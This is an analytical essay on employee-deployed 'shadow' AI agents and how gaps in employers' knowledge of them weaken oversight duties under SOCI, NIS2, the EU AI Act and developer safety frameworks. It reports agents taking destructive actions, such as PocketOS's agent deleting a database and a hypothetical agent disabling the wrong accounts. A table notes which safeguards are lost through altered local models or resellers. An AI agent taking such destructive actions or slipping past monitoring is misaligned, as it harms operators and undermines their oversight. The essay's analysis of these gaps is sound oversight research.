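Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure (SOCI) Act covers 11 sectors and doesn't single out any technology. According to Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, operators' main duties under the Act are to register their assets, report cyber incidents and maintain a risk management programme that covers suppliers, staff and physical hazards as well as computers. The EU's NIS2 directive has similar aims, and its required security measures include asset management. These duties apply to the infrastructure rather than the AI, so an operator can't argue, as a deployer might under the AI Act, that an unauthorised agent is someone else's responsibility.

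An unreviewed agent can make an operator's records inaccurate. Such laws assume that the operator can reconstruct what happened after a failure, and that its systems are identifiable and "bounded", which Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues define as having a clear scope and owner. For example, an administrator at a water company might use an agent to clean up old user accounts. The agent sends details of the company's systems to a model provider that isn't on the list of suppliers. If it disables the wrong accounts, the changes appear in the log under the administrator's name. The risk programme still describes the company as it was before the agent arrived, so an auditor who reads it will find nothing wrong.

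Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues call this "assurance erosion", meaning that an organisation looks compliant but lacks the records to prove that its oversight works. Incident reporting has the same weakness, because an operator can report only what it notices. The argument is persuasive, but it is still a prediction, and the interviews revealed no major incident.

### Official guidance on agents

Most guidance on agents begins with an organisation's decision to deploy one. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Vectra AI points out that an organisation can't map or measure the risks of a system it doesn't know it has. The Australian Signals Directorate's advice to give agents separate identities and phase in their access also depends on the organisation knowing about the agent. An employee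 who installs an agent has usually given it all of their own access, under their own name, within hours.

Security research often makes the same assumption. Canale and Soulis review work on how attackers can hijack agents and say that these studies and frameworks "presuppose that the organisation knows which agents run where".

Some of the official advice works without a list of deployed agents. If an employer applies the rule of minimum permissions to staff as well as agents, giving each staff account access only to what the job requires, it also limits every agent that runs under those accounts, including the ones it never finds.

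### What AI developers promise

AI developers' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, focus mainly on models. The developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities and decides what safeguards it needs. An employee who uses that model without permission gets the same trained behaviour as one with permission.

EU law divides responsibility in a similar way. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), when an agent is built on another company's model, the model's provider has one set of duties and whoever provides or deploys the agent has another. If an employer doesn't know about the agent, only the second set becomes harder to meet.

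Business terms rely more on the employer, typically making it responsible for its users and giving its administrators control over accounts and settings. When an employee uses a personal account, the employee is the customer. A provider that notices misuse can warn or suspend that person but may not know who employs them. If a developer judges a model safe to release partly because business customers will supervise it, unreviewed use also weakens that judgement.

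### Which safeguards survive

The table compares three ways an employee might run an unreviewed agent. Its first three safeguards come with the model or product, and the last four depend on the employer.

| Safeguard | Commercial agent on a personal account | Agent with a locally run model | Home-made agent that calls a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Survive | Survive only if the user leaves the model unaltered | Survive |
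| Provider's monitoring for misuse | Survives | Lost | Survives, but is weaker through a reseller |
| Default permission prompts | Survive unless the employee turns them off | Depend on the agent program | Lost unless the author writes them |
| Access limits | Hold at the level of the employee's own login | The same | The same |
| Logs of the agent's actions | With the provider or on the employee's computer | On the computer, if the agent keeps any | Only if the author added them |
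| Human approval | Only by the employee | Only by the employee | Only by the employee |
| Incident reporting | Only if somebody notices or owns up | The same | The same |

A home-made agent with a local model has the weaknesses of both of the last two columns. An agent can also move between columns, because most let the user switch models by changing one setting. A commercial coding agent that a provider monitors may lose that monitoring after a switch. If an employee reaches a model through a reseller such as OpenRouter, the model's developer may know only which reseller was used, not who the employee is.

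Access limits are the only employer safeguard that works in every column of the table, though they restrict the agent much less when the user is an administrator. Human approval becomes a formality, because the only person who can approve the agent's actions is the person who wanted the agent.

### Does the gap undermine these policies?

Vectra AI writes that shadow AI makes regulatory compliance "impossible". Sceptics can reply that providers' safeguards already cover the most serious risks, that much unreviewed use is low-stakes and that approval is often a formality.

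They are largely right about grave risks when the model runs on a provider's servers. Someone who asks for help with a biological weapon should get the same refusal on a personal account as on a company one. A local model with altered safeguards is an exception, though an employer's security review wouldn't stop a determined person from running one at home.

But the harms employers have reported are more ordinary, and model providers are badly placed to prevent them. PocketOS's agent ran on a leading commercial model and still deleted the company's database. A provider can't know which storage volume holds a customer's only backups.

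Vectra AI cites a Harmonic Security analysis of 22.4 million workplace prompts that counted 579,113 exposures of sensitive data. If those exposures come from the same prompts and each prompt counts once, about 2.6% of prompts exposed anything sensitive. That rate supports the sceptics' view of low-stakes use, but less so when risk is measured per person. Someone who sends 100 prompts, each with an independent 2.6% chance of exposing something, has a 93% chance of doing so at least once. Only 16.9% of the exposures were on personal free accounts, so most happened elsewhere, possibly on accounts that employers had approved.

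Prompts are also a poor guide to how much harm an agent could do, because that depends on what the agent can access. The AI office suite in the Vercel breach would not have seemed dangerous from a description of its tasks.

The claim that approval is a formality has the best support. Newswire's *Hidden Work and Shadow AI Are Driving Health System AI Pilots* reports a study of health systems in which 24% of respondents had a clear, documented and enforced staff policy on tools such as ChatGPT, while 52% had a policy with limited awareness or enforcement. TechRadar cites a report by the security company UpGuard in which nearly 90% of security professionals used unapproved AI tools themselves. That rate is far above those in most employee surveys, but even half of it would be a concern because security professionals run the reviews.

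According to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, many companies point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight of the AI systems they know about. IAPP thinks they should be able to name the reviewer, show what triggers an intervention and produce a record of what happened when the system misbehaved.

If approval is a formality, an unreviewed agent may be little more dangerous than a reviewed one. That is a poor defence of policies that rely on review, however, because they then fail for reviewed agents too. The two problems multiply. If an employer knows about a share k of its agents and really carries out a duty for a share q of those, the duty covers

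k × q

of all its agents. With k = 0.3, the most that CrowdStrike's customer could have known about, and q = 0.5, that is 15%. The employer could double it to 30% either by finding twice as many agents or by doing the job properly for the ones it already knows.

Vectra AI's word "impossible" is therefore too strong, but the sceptics' replies do not solve the main problem. Oversight, logs, incident reports and risk programmes depend on knowing which agents are in use and recording what they do, so unknown agents badly weaken these duties. They hardly affect duties about what a developer may release.

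### Approved substitutes and the 89% claim

The most popular remedy is to give staff an approved tool good enough to replace the unapproved ones. The best-known figure cited for it is an 89% cut in unauthorised AI use at one health system. TechRadar published this figure without a source, in an opinion piece by an employee of the company Resilience. Vectra AI credits it to Healthcare Brew, a trade publication, and adds that clinicians saved 32 minutes a day. Neither TechRadar nor Vectra AI names the health system or gives the number of staff, the period or the method of measuring unauthorised use. Vectra AI's guide also presents the result as coming from several "healthcare organizations", and as a general rule about what happens when employers provide approved tools.

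The other figures that Vectra AI credits to Healthcare Brew resemble those in Wolters Kluwer (2026), a survey of more than 500 healthcare workers about why they use unapproved tools. A single survey can't measure a fall over time, so if Healthcare Brew did report the 89% figure, it probably came from another source.

Even if the 89% figure is accurate, it may overstate the benefit of approving tools. TechRadar describes a health system that replaced a ban with approved tools. Suppose 1,000 employees used ChatGPT despite the ban, the health system then approved ChatGPT, and 890 of them moved to company accounts. Unauthorised use would fall by 89% although everyone still used the same tool. That could still be worthwhile, because a company account may protect patients' data better. But an employer that approved a popular agent product without checking what it could access would turn hundreds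 of unreviewed agents into approved ones without reducing the risk. The 89% figure therefore shouldn't be used to estimate what approved substitutes achieve.

*How an Australian healthcare organisation cut Shadow AI prompts by 92.8%*, a case study by the vendor Aona, describes an unnamed customer whose staff used at least seven unapproved platforms even though the organisation had already approved Microsoft Copilot. The organisation blocked unwanted platforms and added checks that appear before a prompt is sent. Aona then counted 32 prompts outside Copilot in 30 days, down from 446.

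The comparison is fair only if the 446 prompts also came from a 30-day period, and Aona's browser extension would have missed anyone who switched to a phone. More importantly, Copilot was available before and after the drop, so the case is better evidence that blocking works, at least inside the browser, than that offering substitutes does.

Hospitals have published more about how staff take up approved chatbots than about what happens to unapproved ones. According to OpenAI, AdventHealth's staff experimented with chatbots while formal policies restricted their use, and its leaders then made adoption of an approved one their main aim. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* covers an internal chatbot that a children's hospital launched in November 2023, and notes that data on hospital employees' use of such tools are sparse. Rising use of an approved tool doesn't prove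 that unapproved use is falling, because people can use both.

Surveys suggest that offering approved AI tools would persuade only some employees to stop using unapproved ones. BlackFog found that 63% of employees think it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offers no approved option, so offering one would remove that excuse. But 24% of the healthcare providers who used unapproved tools told Wolters Kluwer that their main reason was better functionality. Approving a tool also doesn't determine which account people use. *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* (Milburn, 2026) reports that around 34% of BlackFog's respondents used free versions of tools their company had approved.

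### Faster review, registers and notices

Tiered review saves effort by giving low-risk tools a lighter check. In the earlier example, 30 agents arrived each month and the security team could fully review 10. Suppose 24 of the 30 have little access, and a light check takes a sixth of the work of a full review. The monthly workload then equals 24/6 + 6 = 10 full reviews, and the team just keeps up. If only 18 of the 30 have little access, the workload equals 18/6 + 12 = 15 full reviews, and the backlog grows again.

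Vectra AI recommends sorting tools into three tiers: fully approved, limited use and prohibited. That makes sense for chatbots, but agents need tiers based on what they can access. Shorter queues might persuade more employees to submit their agents, since many who skip approval say it is too slow. FedRAMP's figures show that reviews can become much faster, but there seems to be no evidence yet that faster reviews reduce unapproved use.

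A register organises what an employer already knows about its AI tools but adds little to it. Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles, is building a central register of all its AI tools, including those that staff adopted before it had a policy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How health systems are tackling the rise of ‘shadow AI’*. It also added AI checkpoints to its process for new software. Both steps help with tools that somebody declares or finds. Article 26 of the EU AI Act bars public authorities from using a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database, but an employee who starts an agent privately is unlikely to check the database first.

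Identifiers are supposed to help with that by marking which actions an agent took. They would work well for commercial products whose makers build them in. A home-made script will carry a label only if its author adds one, and an agent that works through a person's login can pass for that person. TechRadar gives the example of an email, which looks the same whether the agent or the employee sent it. A company could require agents to use separate, labelled accounts. That would make unlabelled use a clear breach of the rules, but the company would still have trouble detecting it.

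Canale and Soulis designed Agent Detector never to block an agent. When it finds one, it shows the employee a notice and records that the employee has acknowledged it. Their experiments measured how well the scanner finds agents, so they don't show whether employees change their behaviour after a notice.

The record would be useful even if they don't. It shows that the agent was on the computer by a certain date, which is more than most employers know. Also, once the security team has a record of an agent and leaves it running, the company is knowingly tolerating it, and will find it much harder to argue that someone else was responsible for monitoring it and reporting incidents.

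### Bans and safer defaults

In a Software AG survey, 46% of employees said they would keep using unapproved tools after a ban. TechRadar cites this finding and considers it obvious from the data that blanket bans fail. Taken literally, though, the finding means up to 54% might stop, which would be a large effect for a measure that is easy to impose. The ban was hypothetical, and people may be bolder or less honest in a survey than when they face a real warning.

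Other evidence against bans is no stronger. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibition barely changes risk, but the result of such a model depends on the assumed rate of compliance. Vectra AI treats Samsung as proof that reactive bans fail, because the company later reversed its ban and developed its own AI. But Samsung might just as easily have reversed a ban that worked, because its engineers missed the tool. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* predicts that organisations with simple, approved ways to use AI will have fewer incidents than those with the strictest bans, which is plausible but isn't a comparison of the two.

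The counterexamples are Aona's customer and the one Australian infrastructure operator that reported no shadow AI after early blocking, but neither could rule out use on personal phones. Bans with technical enforcement probably reduce use on company computers, but nobody knows how much of that use moves elsewhere. Agent use may be less likely to move, because agents usually need a company computer or account.

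Safe defaults work even when the employer doesn't know about the agent. A commercial agent that runs in a sandbox by default and asks before deleting anything protects an employee who has never read a policy, whether they use a personal or a company account. But developers don't always choose the safer setting, and OpenClaw 2.0 still left its sandbox off by default. Home-made agents have no vendor to set their defaults.

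The companies that run the systems agents act on can cover part of that gap. The delay Railway added after the PocketOS incident lets customers undo a deletion whether it came from a commercial agent, a home-made script or an engineer. Employers can similarly require an administrator's approval before any outside app connects to a work account. No before-and-after figures seem to exist for either measure, but both would work on an agent that is missing from every list.
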